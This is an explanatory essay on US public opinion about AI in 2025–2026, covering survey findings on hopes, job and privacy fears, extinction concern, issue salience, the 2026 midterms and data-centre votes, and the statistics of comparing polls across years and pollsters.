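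The AI company Anthropic (2026) also found that people put medicine first. In the first of a series of surveys called the Anthropic Public Record, the company asked people to choose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17. Of those surveyed, 48% chose curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's, followed by 36% who chose helping people with disabilities. If everyone had chosen at random, about 18% would have chosen each hope. The 48% who chose curing diseases don't necessarily expect AI to do it, because people could choose a hope they thought unlikely, and those with no hopes for AI could still pick from the list.

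YouGov surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over from its opt-in panel in November and December 2025, with quotas in each state for age, gender, education and race. The results were weighted by those traits and by location, but not by AI use or politics. Anthropic gives a margin of error of 0.6 points, which implies an effective sample of about 27,000. The survey oversampled people from small states, so their answers count for less in the national figures. A sample this large is useful mainly for comparing states.

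Anthropic also had an interest in the subject and chose the questions. Some results are unflattering to the industry, such as the finding that only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. Strong support for government involvement, however, suits Anthropic, which has proposed mandatory safety testing. The medical result is more convincing because Annenberg found much the same with a random sample and a different question.

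People were less hopeful about AI's practical benefits in October. ABC News reports that only 34% of Ipsos's respondents saw a "big chance" that AI would make everyday tasks easier, 20% that it would make people more productive, and 13% that it would create many new jobs. In the same survey, 73% saw a "high risk" of AI hacking secure computer systems. "Big chance" and "high risk" are similar enough to compare, but the benefits ABC News reports don't include medical research, which people are most hopeful about.

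### Better for me than for society

Pew's February survey asked people, in the same words, what impact they expected AI to have on society and on their own lives over the next 20 years. For society, 16% expected a positive impact and 40% a negative one, compared with 23% and 31% for themselves. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) shows the largest difference in the "very negative" answer, which 20% chose for society and 12% for themselves.

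Ipsos's respondents made a similar distinction, calling AI bad for society by 57% to 42% but splitting 50% to 49% on whether it was good or bad for them personally. That near tie contradicts the title of Roser's article, which says that more Americans are negative "no matter how you ask", although the Ipsos survey is one of the five he uses. *How do voters feel about AI?* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which half of voters thought AI was a good thing in day-to-day life and 37% thought it was a good thing for society.

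The Wisconsin survey measured risks and benefits separately, so its results suggest where the difference comes from. These are the shares of respondents who chose one of the two highest ratings.

| | High risk | High benefit |
|---|---|---|
| For society | 49% | 26% |
| For the average American | 35% | 23% |
| For you personally | 24% | 25% |

People expected about as much benefit for themselves as for society, but only half as many saw a high risk to themselves as to society. This difference may be realistic rather than wishful thinking. A retired person may have no job to lose and still worry about other people's jobs, and false news can damage an election without harming any particular voter.

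### Jobs, privacy and misuse

Among the harms surveyed, poll results are most consistent on job loss. In Pew's June survey, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years and 5% expected more. In March, Quinnipiac found that 70% expected fewer jobs and 7% expected more. In Gallup's survey, nearly eight in ten expected fewer jobs over the next decade and 6% expected more, according to Semafor. The share expecting fewer jobs was a little lower in opt-in surveys, at 63% in YouGov's February survey and 65% in May in CBS News (2026), which also used YouGov. CBS found that 18% expected more jobs, compared with 7% in YouGov's survey. Part of that difference may arise because all of CBS's published answers come from people who made a choice, whereas nearly a fifth of YouGov's February respondents gave no prediction.

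Fewer people fear for their own jobs. Two surveys from early 2026 seem to agree on the number, but they used different bases. Quinnipiac found that 30% of *employed* adults were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete. Annenberg found that 29% of *all* adults were worried about losing their job or having their hours cut because of AI. Since 30% of Annenberg's respondents weren't working, the share among those who were is

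$$\frac{29}{100-30} \approx 41\%$$

Annenberg's question covered shorter hours as well as job loss, so it makes sense that more workers said yes to it.

In Pew's survey, 71% said AI would make their personal information less secure, and 3% said more secure. Annenberg's figures for privacy and data security, in the table above, are almost the same. In Anthropic's survey, the most common fears were job loss (64%), "cognitive dependency", or becoming unable to think for oneself (56%), and misinformation (52%). These figures count everyone who was at least "somewhat worried", so they can't be compared with the 48% who chose curing disease as a top hope. Dependency also worried Ipsos respondents, 62% of whom saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI.

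For now, people seem mostly to fear that they will come to depend on AI in the future, or that others will depend on it. Only about a fifth of those who told Anthropic they were worried about dependency would feel significant disruption if AI became unavailable tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who weren't worried.

More people worry about humans using AI to do harm than about AI acting on its own. In Quinnipiac University's September 2026 poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. Anthropic's respondents also mentioned crime, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue". But Quinnipiac made respondents choose between the two concerns, so the 52% includes people who are nearly as concerned about autonomous AI.

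### What "73% are concerned" means

In the same September poll, Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of respondents, 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. Quinnipiac put the combined 73% in its headline. Roser reads that figure as the share who "believe there is a risk" that AI could threaten humanity's survival.

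That reading is reasonable, but it doesn't follow that 73% think extinction is likely. Concern depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how probable it is. If every American put the chance of extinction at 3%, all of them could sensibly be very concerned without thinking it likely. Also, respondents were asked only whether AI "could potentially threaten" survival. Someone can believe that a threat will arise and that people will overcome it.

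Some of the 35% who are "somewhat concerned" may say they are concerned about any danger they're asked about, as some YouGov respondents seemed to do in 2023 when the question was about an alien invasion. Quinnipiac asked its question after a series of public warnings about rogue AI agents, which probably made the danger easier to imagine.

A month later, Ipsos asked for something closer to a judgement of probability, and ABC News reports that 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI. Respondents evidently distinguished between risks, since 73% saw a high risk of hacking and 54% saw a high risk of rising inequality. But "high risk" still doesn't specify a probability, and a person might call a 5% chance of extinction high and a 5% chance of rain low. To find out how many people think extinction is likely, a pollster would have to ask whether it is more likely than not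 by a given date.

### Who is more worried

Quinnipiac's March question about day-to-day life shows that sex and income can matter more than party.

| Group | More good than harm | More harm than good |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 42% | 49% |
| Women | 26% | 61% |
| Republicans | 39% | 52% |
| Democrats | 32% | 59% |
| Household income under $50,000 | 26% | 60% |
| Household income over $200,000 | 52% | 41% |
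| Born 1997–2008 | 36% | 55% |
| Born 1946–1964 | 33% | 58% |

Women chose "more harm" by a margin of 35 points and men by 7, and this 28-point gap was twice as large as the one between the parties. The sexes also differed on Quinnipiac's question about health care, where men expected more good than harm by 51% to 36% and women expected more harm than good by 53% to 35%. In the Wisconsin survey, 51% of women and 45% of men saw a high risk to society. People with the highest incomes were the only group in the table with a positive view. They are a small part of the sample, so their exact figures are uncertain, but Fox News also found that 54% of voters in households earning $100,000 or more were favourable.

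The two generations in the table of Quinnipiac's results hardly differ, which is unusual. In Pew's February survey, 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative impact on society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. In Ipsos's survey, 65% of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. Quinnipiac asked about people's own lives instead, but adults under 30 in Pew's survey were also more negative about AI's impact on them personally (37%, against 28% of those aged 50 and over), so Pew's data don't support the difference in questions as an explanation. Quinnipiac's result could be partly chance, since its generations are small subgroups. On jobs, its youngest respondents were the most pessimistic, with 81% expecting fewer opportunities.

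Party differences depend heavily on the question. Ipsos found that 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans called AI bad for society, while 51% of Republicans called it good. A poll summarised in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a wider gap in September, when 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks "very serious". But in the Wisconsin survey of October 2025, 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans saw a high risk to society. The gap in Annenberg's summer 2026 survey was between these, with 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expecting a negative impact on the country. The Wisconsin survey is the oldest, so the parties may have moved apart since, but differences in the questions could also explain the wider gaps in later surveys.

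People who use AI more are less negative about it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the country, and 9% expected a positive one. For light users the figures were 40% and 14%, and heavy users were evenly split. Anthropic found that 70% of people who never used AI at work were worried about job loss, compared with 54% of those who used it daily at work.

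Neither survey shows that using AI makes people like it. People who already liked AI are more likely to have tried it, and Anthropic's heaviest users were disproportionately young, male, employed and educated. Greater use also does not always go with a more favorable view, since young people use chatbots more than older people do but are more pessimistic about AI's effect on society.

### Support for rules

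The groups differ less about regulation. Annenberg found in the summer that 68% of adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22% about the right amount and 8% too much. Ipsos offered similar answers in October, and two-thirds chose "not enough" and 22% "about the right amount". In both surveys 80% of Democrats wanted more regulation, as did 58% of Republicans in Annenberg's and 54% in Ipsos's. Among heavy AI users in Annenberg's survey, 63% wanted more. Quinnipiac found in March that a somewhat higher share, 74%, thought the government was not doing enough, but its question asked only whether the government was doing enough or not.

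These questions don't include the possible drawbacks of rules. In a question from Quinnipiac's September poll that did, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. This is better evidence of support for rules than another result from the same poll, in which 91% thought it important to establish "guardrails", a word few people would object to. Still, a public that mostly thinks AI is moving too fast may not see slower development as much of a drawback.

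Public support for AI rules comes with little trust in the government to write them. In Pew's February survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use it responsibly. In Anthropic's survey, 20% trusted the federal government to make decisions about AI, 15% trusted AI companies, and 43% trusted independent experts.

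## Measuring how much people care

In September 2026, AP-NORC asked adults about the pace of AI development, and 64% said it was too fast, Scripps News reported. The same month, Gallup asked Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. About 1% gave an answer that Gallup categorized under computers and technology.

Both results can be accurate. AP-NORC measured what people think of AI when a pollster raises the subject. Gallup's question comes closer to measuring salience, which is how much people think about an issue and how much it affects their choices. A senator who wonders whether voters would punish her for ignoring AI needs to know its salience. Even a large majority in a poll like AP-NORC's might not worry her, because people may care more about other issues or may have had no opinion until someone asked.

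### Opinions formed on the spot

The political scientist Philip Converse argued in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) that many people have no settled opinion on issues that politicians fight over. He used survey interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

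Suppose a share *s* of people have a firm opinion and always give the same answer, while everyone else picks one of two sides at random. The share who take the same side twice is then

$$s + \frac{1-s}{2}$$

For this to equal 0.65, *s* must be 0.30, so only 30% of those who answered would have had a firm opinion. Converse estimated the share at under a fifth for a question about leaving electric power and housing to private business.

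People also give inconsistent answers when they really change their minds. If that explained most of the inconsistency, answers from four years apart should match less well than answers from two years apart, because more people would have had time to change. On the power and housing question they matched about equally well, which suggests that most of the changes were random. Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague questions can make people with real opinions look inconsistent. His objection applies to questions about AI too, since people picture very different things when they read "AI".

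For *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), George Bishop and three colleagues asked residents of the Cincinnati area whether the government should repeal the "1975 Public Affairs Act", a law the researchers had made up. About a third gave an opinion. Far fewer did when the interviewer first asked whether they had one. Unlike the people who claim to use Fizzypress, these respondents had no money to gain, and were probably trying to be helpful.

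John Zaller and Stanley Feldman offered a less bleak explanation in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992). They argued that most people have many thoughts about an issue, some of them contradictory, and answer according to whichever come to mind. For example, someone might have six worries and four hopes about AI and think of three at random when a pollster calls. Of the 120 possible sets of three, 80 contain more worries than hopes, so this person will sound worried two times out of three. If every American had the same six worries and four hopes, a poll would still find that 67% were worried and 33% were hopeful. In a second poll of the same people, 44% would give the opposite answer, although nobody had learned anything or changed their mind.

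Polls from 2023 suggest that opinion on AI was unsettled in this way. In January, Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and 9% of adults expected it to do more good than harm. In April, Rethink Priorities asked a similar question without that description, and the figure was 48%. The samples and answer options also differed, but Monmouth's description probably explains part of the gap because it brings film robots to mind. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) reports that the median estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 was 1% in one survey and 15% in another.

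Giving people a list of answers can make their opinions look firmer than they are. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from late 2024 with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. When asked how AI would affect the number of jobs, 66% expected fewer and 24% expected more, which leaves about 10% in between. When asked to describe in their own words how automation and AI would affect work, 37% were pessimistic, 11% were optimistic and 23% were balanced. The other 30% said they didn't know or wrote something unclassifiable. The comparison is rough because the written question also covered wages and job quality, and a language model sorted the answers. Still, many people who chose a side from the list seem to have had little to say about it.

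### What people bring up themselves

The gap between answers to direct questions and what people bring up themselves was already wide in 2023. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 51% supported a pause on some AI research and 25% opposed it. But when the same people chose the most likely cause of human extinction from a list, 42% chose nuclear war, 8% a pandemic and 4% AI. In addition, 72% said they worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects in daily life. Rethink Priorities warned that polls on such an unfamiliar subject might be recording "pseudo-opinions", Bishop's term. AI Impacts added that AI was the top political issue for less than 1% of people, citing Gallup's question about the country's most important problem.

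Three years later, the answers to that question had hardly moved. The wording, which Gallup (2026) prints in its July topline, is "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" People can give more than one answer. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* has these figures for September 2026:

| Problem | Share naming it |
|---|---|
| The government or poor leadership | 30% |
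| High cost of living | 13% |
| The economy in general | 11% |
| Immigration | 10% |
| Healthcare | 3% |
| Unemployment or jobs | 1% |
| Environment, pollution or climate change | 1% |
| Advancement of computers or technology | 1% |

Gallup has no separate category for AI. It might count an answer like "AI is taking our jobs" under unemployment, but that category is also at only 1%. Technology was at 1% in April, August and September, and below half a percent in March, May, June and July. With about 1,000 people per poll, a result of 1% has a margin of error of at least 0.6 points, so these changes don't show a trend.

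The 99% of Americans who didn't name AI may still care about it, because the open question identifies the few problems that dominate people's thinking and gives little information about the order of the rest. An issue that came second for everyone could score zero. Healthcare got only 3%, yet *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026), another Gallup report, lists it among voters' top three priorities in October, alongside the economy and the war with Iran.

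AI now ranks high on some lists of public fears. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) describes a Chapman University survey in which people feared AI's effects on politics or the economy more than climate change, cyberterrorism or running short of money. In 2023, according to AI Impacts, people were more concerned about climate change, nuclear war and pandemics than about AI. The surveys asked different questions, so they can't show how much fear has grown. People are also more likely to express concern about an issue when a survey lists it, as they were when Quinnipiac named one in its question about human survival.

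### The case for asking anyway

In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Eileen Yam, who directs research on science and society at Pew, defended polling people about AI this early, even though so many answers are improvised. She said that 95% of adults had heard at least a little about AI, so the subject isn't as obscure as critics suppose. Pew avoids technical terms such as "algorithmic bias" and often offers "not sure" as an answer. A third of adults chose "not sure" when asked whether AI would benefit or harm them personally, and Yam compared them to undecided voters. She also argued that nobody can measure a change without an early figure to compare it with. Pew knows how far internet use has spread because it was already asking about it in the 1990s, when about 40% of adults were online.

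Her argument about change is the stronger one. Hearing of AI is a low bar, and Pew Research Center (2026) found in February that half of the 96% who had heard of it had heard only "a little". But awareness has grown, and only a series that began early could show it. The share who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 48% in February 2026, while the share who had heard nothing fell from 15% to 3%.

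Pew's lopsided results are also better evidence of real opinions than awareness is, because random answers can't produce them. In June 2026, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. If people without an opinion chose evenly among the three answers, at most 9% of the sample guessed each one. Guesses would then make up at most 27% of all answers, and at least 43% of adults (52 minus 9) would really have been more concerned. People who guess may prefer the answer "equally", in which case there could be more of them, but the gap between concern and excitement would remain.

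Pew's results have been steady since 2023, but this is weaker evidence because random answers tend to cancel out. The total could stay at 51% every year even if many people changed their answers each time.

### Using AI and worrying about it

In the February survey, 49% of adults said they used chatbots, including 24% who did so at least once a day. In the same survey, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly. Those shares add up to 112%, so at least 12% of adults, and probably many more, both use chatbots and think AI is advancing too quickly.

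Economists commonly argue that what people do is better evidence of their preferences than what they say, because choices take time or money, while people may tell a pollster whatever sounds responsible. By this reasoning, people would stop using AI if they thought it was as harmful as they say. Andreessen made a version of this argument when he contrasted voters' panic in polls with their behaviour.

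But a person's choice shows only which of their own available options they prefer. In a town of 1,000 people, for example, a chatbot might save each user time worth $5 a week, while each user adds $8 a week to the town's electricity costs, which all residents split evenly. Anyone who starts using it gains $5 and pays less than one cent of the $8 they add. So everyone uses it and ends up $3 a week worse off than if no one did. All 1,000 people could consistently vote to restrict the chatbot and keep using it until the vote passed.

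This example shows only that we can't tell what people want for society from what they use, not that AI is like the town. Just Capital found that most heavy users supported pausing or slowing AI development, which is consistent with this.

People who use AI don't always like it, either. Among chatbot users in Pew's survey, 36% said they enjoyed using them a great deal or a fair amount, and 25% said not too much or not at all. Some of that second group may use chatbots because their job requires it, since 38% of working adults use them for work. Other people encounter AI without choosing to, for example in the summaries at the top of search results, which 60% say they read.

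Not using AI is similarly hard to interpret. Among adults who don't use chatbots, 60% cited lack of interest as a major reason, 54% concern about their personal information and 45% distrust of the answers (people could give several major reasons). Only the last two are objections to AI. People's behaviour does show that they get something out of AI, but to learn what they want done about it, a researcher has to observe their political behaviour.

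### Signing a petition

Battiston and colleagues asked people whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and 64% of those who had read no political message said yes. They then offered everyone a choice of three real Change.org petitions, one welcoming AI, one warning about it and one balanced. About 43% said they would sign. These people got a link to their chosen petition at the end of the survey, but only about 3% of the whole sample signed, or roughly one in 14 of those who had said they would.

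Part of the drop may be due to inconvenience. The polling company didn't allow the link to appear next to the question, so people had to finish the survey and then go to another site to sign a public petition. The study also didn't compare AI with other issues. If only 1% had signed a petition on pensions, 3% would look high. So the result shows how much people can overstate their willingness to act, but not that they are less willing to act on AI than on other issues.

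Of those who were willing to sign a petition and had read no political message, 27% chose the one welcoming AI, but it received only 12% of all the actual signatures. Another 38% chose the petition warning about AI, which received 36% of the signatures. This suggests that supporters of AI were less likely than opponents to follow through, although the researchers couldn't link signatures to individual answers.

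The study's main purpose was to find out how people respond when politicians talk about AI. Before answering, some participants read a statement by an invented politician. The pessimistic version, which promised to protect workers, raised demand for intervention by 6.7 points but had no clear effect on willingness to sign. An optimistic version lowered willingness to sign by 3 points and a balanced one by 3.5. A message can therefore change what people say they want without making them more willing to act. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why parties had avoided the subject.

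About two months later, they questioned 2,991 of the same people again and found no remaining difference between the groups. Zaller and Feldman's theory would predict this, since a speech read in October is no longer the first thing that comes to mind in December. But with the smaller sample of about 750 people per group, the margin of error for a difference in demand for intervention is almost 5 points, so the second survey could have missed an effect half the size of the original 6.7 points.

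### AI and the 2026 elections

An issue can move votes only if people care about it and think the parties would handle it differently. In early 2026, many Americans saw little difference on AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports how Americans answered when asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better or worse job than Donald Trump in eight areas. On AI regulation, 24% said "about the same", the highest share for any area. On immigration, only 7% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans gave that answer.

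Party loyalty still explained most of the answers. On AI, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said Harris would have done better, a gap of 65 points. This was the narrowest of the eight gaps, but those on immigration, inflation and the economy were only about ten points wider. Pew Research Center separately found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, which is better evidence that voters had not divided along party lines on AI. *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), Punchbowl News' April survey of senior congressional aides, found that only 6% put AI or data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters in November, compared with 93% for inflation.

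After the vote, two polls gave opposite impressions of how much AI mattered to voters. When the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked what had driven people's votes, AI came last, at 1%, according to Brent Buchanan, who runs the firm (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote (Gage, 2026, *The AI Factions*). Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) also says that a majority told exit pollsters that data centres were a top issue.

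The most likely explanation is that the polls used different questions. Cygnal seems to have asked for the main reason for a person's vote, while NBC let voters rate any number of issues as major factors. Someone who rated the economy, healthcare and data centres as major factors and voted mostly on the economy would count towards NBC's 56% but not Cygnal's 1%. Neither number measures how many people would have voted differently if AI had not been an issue. The 56% is also hard to interpret without knowing how many voters rated each of the other issues as a major factor.

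Commentators also disagreed about how much AI affected the 2026 midterms. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argues that anger over data centres helped Democrats win. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that the Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia included hard-line stances against data centres in their platforms. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI didn't decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

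Hashim has the better case so far. Democrats won almost everywhere, including in states that few people expected them to take, so victories by candidates who opposed data centres are weak evidence that the issue helped them. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) cites a Semafor report that Democrats ran advertisements against tech companies or data centres in more than 130 federal and governors' races. If the issue moved votes, those candidates should have gained more than Democrats in similar places who ran no such advertisements. That comparison would be more informative than any of the exit polls.

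Voters decided 41 local measures on data centres, and the side opposing development won 40 of them. Edgewater, Florida, added a ban to its city charter. Local campaigns tend to get a measure onto the ballot where opposition is already strong, so these towns aren't typical. But opposition is common elsewhere too. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that big majorities of voters opposed building data centres in their own communities.

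A ballot measure is a good guide to what voters think about an issue but a poor guide to how much they care, because it presents the issue on its own. Voters deciding on a data centre don't have to weigh it against the cost of living, as they do when choosing a senator. To learn how much they cared, a researcher could compare turnout with that of similar towns that had no measure, or count how many people voted for governor but left the data centre question blank.

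Opposing a data centre also isn't the same as opposing AI, since people may object to the noise or electricity bills and have no view on chatbots. Voters who were angry about those bills may have told pollsters that the cost of living decided their vote, which would hide some of AI's influence. Mills reports that Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told a panel that voters were less angry about any one effect of AI than about a world that seemed to be slipping out of their control.

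The parties may be starting to separate on AI. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports a 21-point Democratic advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters. The sponsor, Climate Power, is an advocacy group with an interest in that result. The advantage also doesn't show that many voters care about the issue.

### Testing the strength of an opinion

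Many polls ask how strongly people feel, which is easy but imprecise. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026), a Gallup report published in May, found that seven in ten adults opposed an AI data centre in their area, and 48% of all adults strongly opposed one. Annenberg found 49% opposed and 31% strongly opposed in February and March. The 30% who gave Annenberg a neutral answer help explain its lower total, but a neutral option should attract people with mild views, so it explains the 17-point difference in strong opposition less well. People give up nothing by saying "strongly", and they seem to use the word loosely.

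Open questions are harder to answer without a real opinion. They work best near the start of a survey. In February, Pew asked people for the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, while 4% gave a negative view of AI and 1% mentioned work or jobs. Pew asked for a type of AI, not a worry, so the low figures don't mean people are calm. To measure worry, a pollster could ask, "What, if anything, have you worried about this week?" and count how many people mention AI.

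If a survey lets people call every issue "very important", most issues will get high scores. A ranking question that asks for the top three issues out of ten forces people to choose, because picking AI means leaving out another issue, such as healthcare or crime. The list should be the same length each time the survey is run, since a longer list lowers every issue's share.

Pollsters can also include a cost in the question. Suppose a pollster divides 2,100 people at random into three groups and asks whether they would support strict safety testing of AI if it added nothing, $10 or $30 a month to their household's bills. If support is 75%, 55% and 35%, the median person would accept a cost between $10 and $30. If support falls from 75% to 20% at $10, most of the people who would support free testing would not support it at that price. Each person should see only one price, because people who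 see all three may treat them as a bargaining exercise.

The best way to check whether people had an opinion is to interview them again. If 80% took the same side on a two-answer question both times, Converse's formula would put the share with firm opinions at 60%. A third interview would help separate real changes of mind from random answers. Pew could apply a similar check to its yearly question about excitement and concern by publishing how many of the panel members who answered in two different years gave the same answer.

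## Comparing years and countries

In June 2025, Pew found that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and a year later the figure was 52%. To tell whether concern really grew, a reader needs the margin of error of the difference. If two polls have margins $m_1$ and $m_2$, it is

$$\sqrt{m_1^2+m_2^2}$$

This is less than the sum of the two margins because the errors are independent and often partly cancel out. The margin was 1.6 points in Pew Research Center's 2025 topline and 1.8 points in the 2026 topline, so the margin of the difference is

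$$\sqrt{1.6^2+1.8^2} \approx 2.4$$

The 2-point rise is smaller than that margin of error, so it is weak evidence of a real change. Pew also rounds its percentages, so the unrounded rise could be anywhere from 1 to 3 points. The share has risen 15 points since November 2021, when it was 37%. That is well outside the margin of error for the difference, which would be only about 2.5 points even if the 2021 margin was as wide as the one for 2026.

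Two results can differ by more than sampling error would usually produce even when the ranges around them overlap, so checking for overlap, as people often do, is too strict a test. If concern had risen from 50% to 53%, the ranges would have been 48.4% to 51.6% and 51.2% to 54.8%. These overlap slightly, but sampling error alone would not usually produce a 3-point rise.

Answers to Pew's question about jobs have changed more clearly. The share of adults who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Pew gives a margin of error of 1.6 points for the earlier survey, so the margin for the difference is again about 2.4 points, well below the 7-point rise. The share expecting more jobs stayed at 5%. The increase seems to have come from people who had expected little difference (down from 14% to 10%) or weren't sure (down from 16% to 14%).

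Most polls are too small to detect changes of a few points. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of at least 3.1 points, so a change between two such polls has to exceed about 4.4 points to be distinguishable from sampling error. The threshold is higher for age groups. Pew's margin for adults under 30 was 4.2 points in 2025 and would have been about 5 in 2026, when the sample was smaller, so a one-year change in that group has to exceed about 6.5 points.

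The formula is for two separate samples, but Pew draws both from one panel. If many of the same people answered in both years and tended to give the same answer, the margin of error for the difference is smaller. For example, if half of the 2026 respondents had also answered in 2025, with a correlation of 0.6 between their two answers, the margin would fall from 2.4 points to about 2.1, and the 2-point rise still wouldn't be convincing.

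### When the survey changes

A result can also change because the pollster did something differently. Pew's 2021 question began by defining AI and spoke of "computer programs". Pew used a new wording a year later, but this probably mattered little, since concern was at 37% with the old wording and 38% with the new one. A real change in opinion could have hidden a wording effect, but only if it was almost exactly the same size and in the opposite direction. Concern later jumped to 52% between two surveys with the same wording.

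The text before the question may have changed too. In 2025, people read a definition of AI, with speech and picture recognition as examples, just before they answered. Pew's 2026 topline shows no definition before the question. If respondents saw none, some may have been thinking of more worrying kinds of AI than speech recognition, which is another reason not to read much into the latest 2-point change.

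Pew's panel surveys were entirely online from October 2016 until June 2024, with tablets for people without internet at home. Pew has since added telephone interviews, but only 181 of the 5,023 people in June 2025 answered that way. If answering by telephone made those people 30 points less likely to say they were concerned, the national figure would fall by about 1 point. Pew also changed its weighting in 2025, from using voter registration in March to using confirmed turnout and vote choice in the 2024 election by June. Neither change can explain the jump, which had already happened by the summer of 2023.

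The hardest change to correct for is in what people mean by AI. Pew's December 2022 survey took place about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Someone who thought of voice assistants in 2022 might have thought of chatbots by 2023, and could have become more concerned about AI without changing their mind about voice assistants. Keeping the wording the same doesn't help, because the words now refer to something else. Pollsters can address this by also asking about specific uses. If Pew repeated its 2021 questions about AI that does household chores or diagnoses illness, it could see whether opinions of those uses had changed too.

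Greater awareness of AI is a less convincing explanation for the jump in concern. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, concern rose by 14 points, while the share of adults who had heard a lot about AI rose by 7. Over the next two years, that share rose by 14 points, from 33% to 47%, but concern hardly changed.

### Why two pollsters don't make a trend

The share of respondents expecting AI to have a negative impact on society was 40% in Pew's February 2026 poll, 47% in YouGov's March poll, and 42% in Annenberg's poll, which overlapped with both. Because the three polls differed in their samples and questions, the 7-point gap between Pew and YouGov doesn't establish that pessimism rose in those few weeks.

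A steady difference between one polling organisation's results and another's is a house effect. If $\theta_t$ is true opinion at time $t$ and $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the house effects of pollsters A and B, then, leaving out sampling error, the difference between a first poll by A and a second by B is

$$(\theta_2+h_B)-(\theta_1+h_A) = (\theta_2-\theta_1)+(h_B-h_A)$$

If A conducts both polls, $h_A$ cancels out, leaving only the change in opinion. A pollster whose results are always 5 points too negative can therefore measure a trend correctly, provided its methods stay the same. To combine results from several pollsters, a researcher must first estimate the house effects, ideally from many polls that asked the same question at about the same time. Polls on AI rarely share a question, so it is usually safer to look at each pollster's series separately and see whether the series move in the same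 direction.

International averages can also change when a survey adds or drops countries. Stanford HAI reports that the share of people in Ipsos's surveys who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose from 52% in 2022 to 59% in 2025, but the set of countries changed over those years. If 29 countries average 55% and a thirtieth joins at 85%, the average rises to 56% without anyone changing their mind.

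The largest change among many countries is probably partly due to chance. Ipsos interviewed 23,216 people in 30 countries in 2025, an average of about 770 per country. If opinion had not changed anywhere, the largest rise among the 30 countries between two surveys of that size would typically be about 5 points. Nervousness about AI in India rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, which is far too much to be chance alone, though a change in the kind of people who answered could explain some of it.

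### Daily and monthly measurement

Yearly polls can miss a change in opinion that reverses between surveys, and they can't show exactly when a change happened. Jason Jones, a sociologist at Stony Brook University, has built a system that surveys 11 Americans on Prolific every day and publishes their anonymous answers automatically. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) reports the results from 8,551 people between April 2024 and May 2026. They rated their agreement with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence" on a seven-point scale, which Jones converted to numbers from −3 to +3. Average support was 0.99 over the first 30 daily estimates and 0.46 over the last 30.

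Jones's comparison of men and women implies that individual answers have a standard deviation of about 1.6, so a daily average of 11 people has a margin of error of almost a full point on the scale. Even a 30-day average comes from only about 330 people and should have a margin of about 0.18. The intervals that Jones publishes for those averages are three to four times narrower. The fall of 0.53 is still convincing with the wider margins, because it is about twice its own margin of 0.25.

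Jones also fitted two straight lines to the series and found that support rose until about 18 April 2025 and then fell. The standard error of that date is 19 days, so the 95% range extends more than five weeks either side. Jones calls this analysis speculative, and fitting two straight lines would produce a breakpoint even if support had turned gradually. Still, a yearly poll could not have dated a turning point to within a few months.

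The written explanations show specific concerns that a percentage can't. The odds that a person mentioned water or electricity rose about 6.5-fold each year. A pollster could use this to decide which concerns to ask about in a new questionnaire.

The system costs about $4.40 a day, including Prolific's fees, and its data are open, but the trade-off is that Jones's sample is neither representative nor weighted. The decline might partly reflect changes in who uses Prolific or accepts the survey. Pew's figures give some reason for caution, since the share of concerned Americans moved by only 1 point between August 2024 and June 2026. But the two results could both be right, because someone who goes from "agree" to "somewhat agree" lowers Jones's average and might still give Pew the same answer as before. Jones predicted that average support would fall to +0.01 in December 2026, so his data will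 soon show whether the trend continued.

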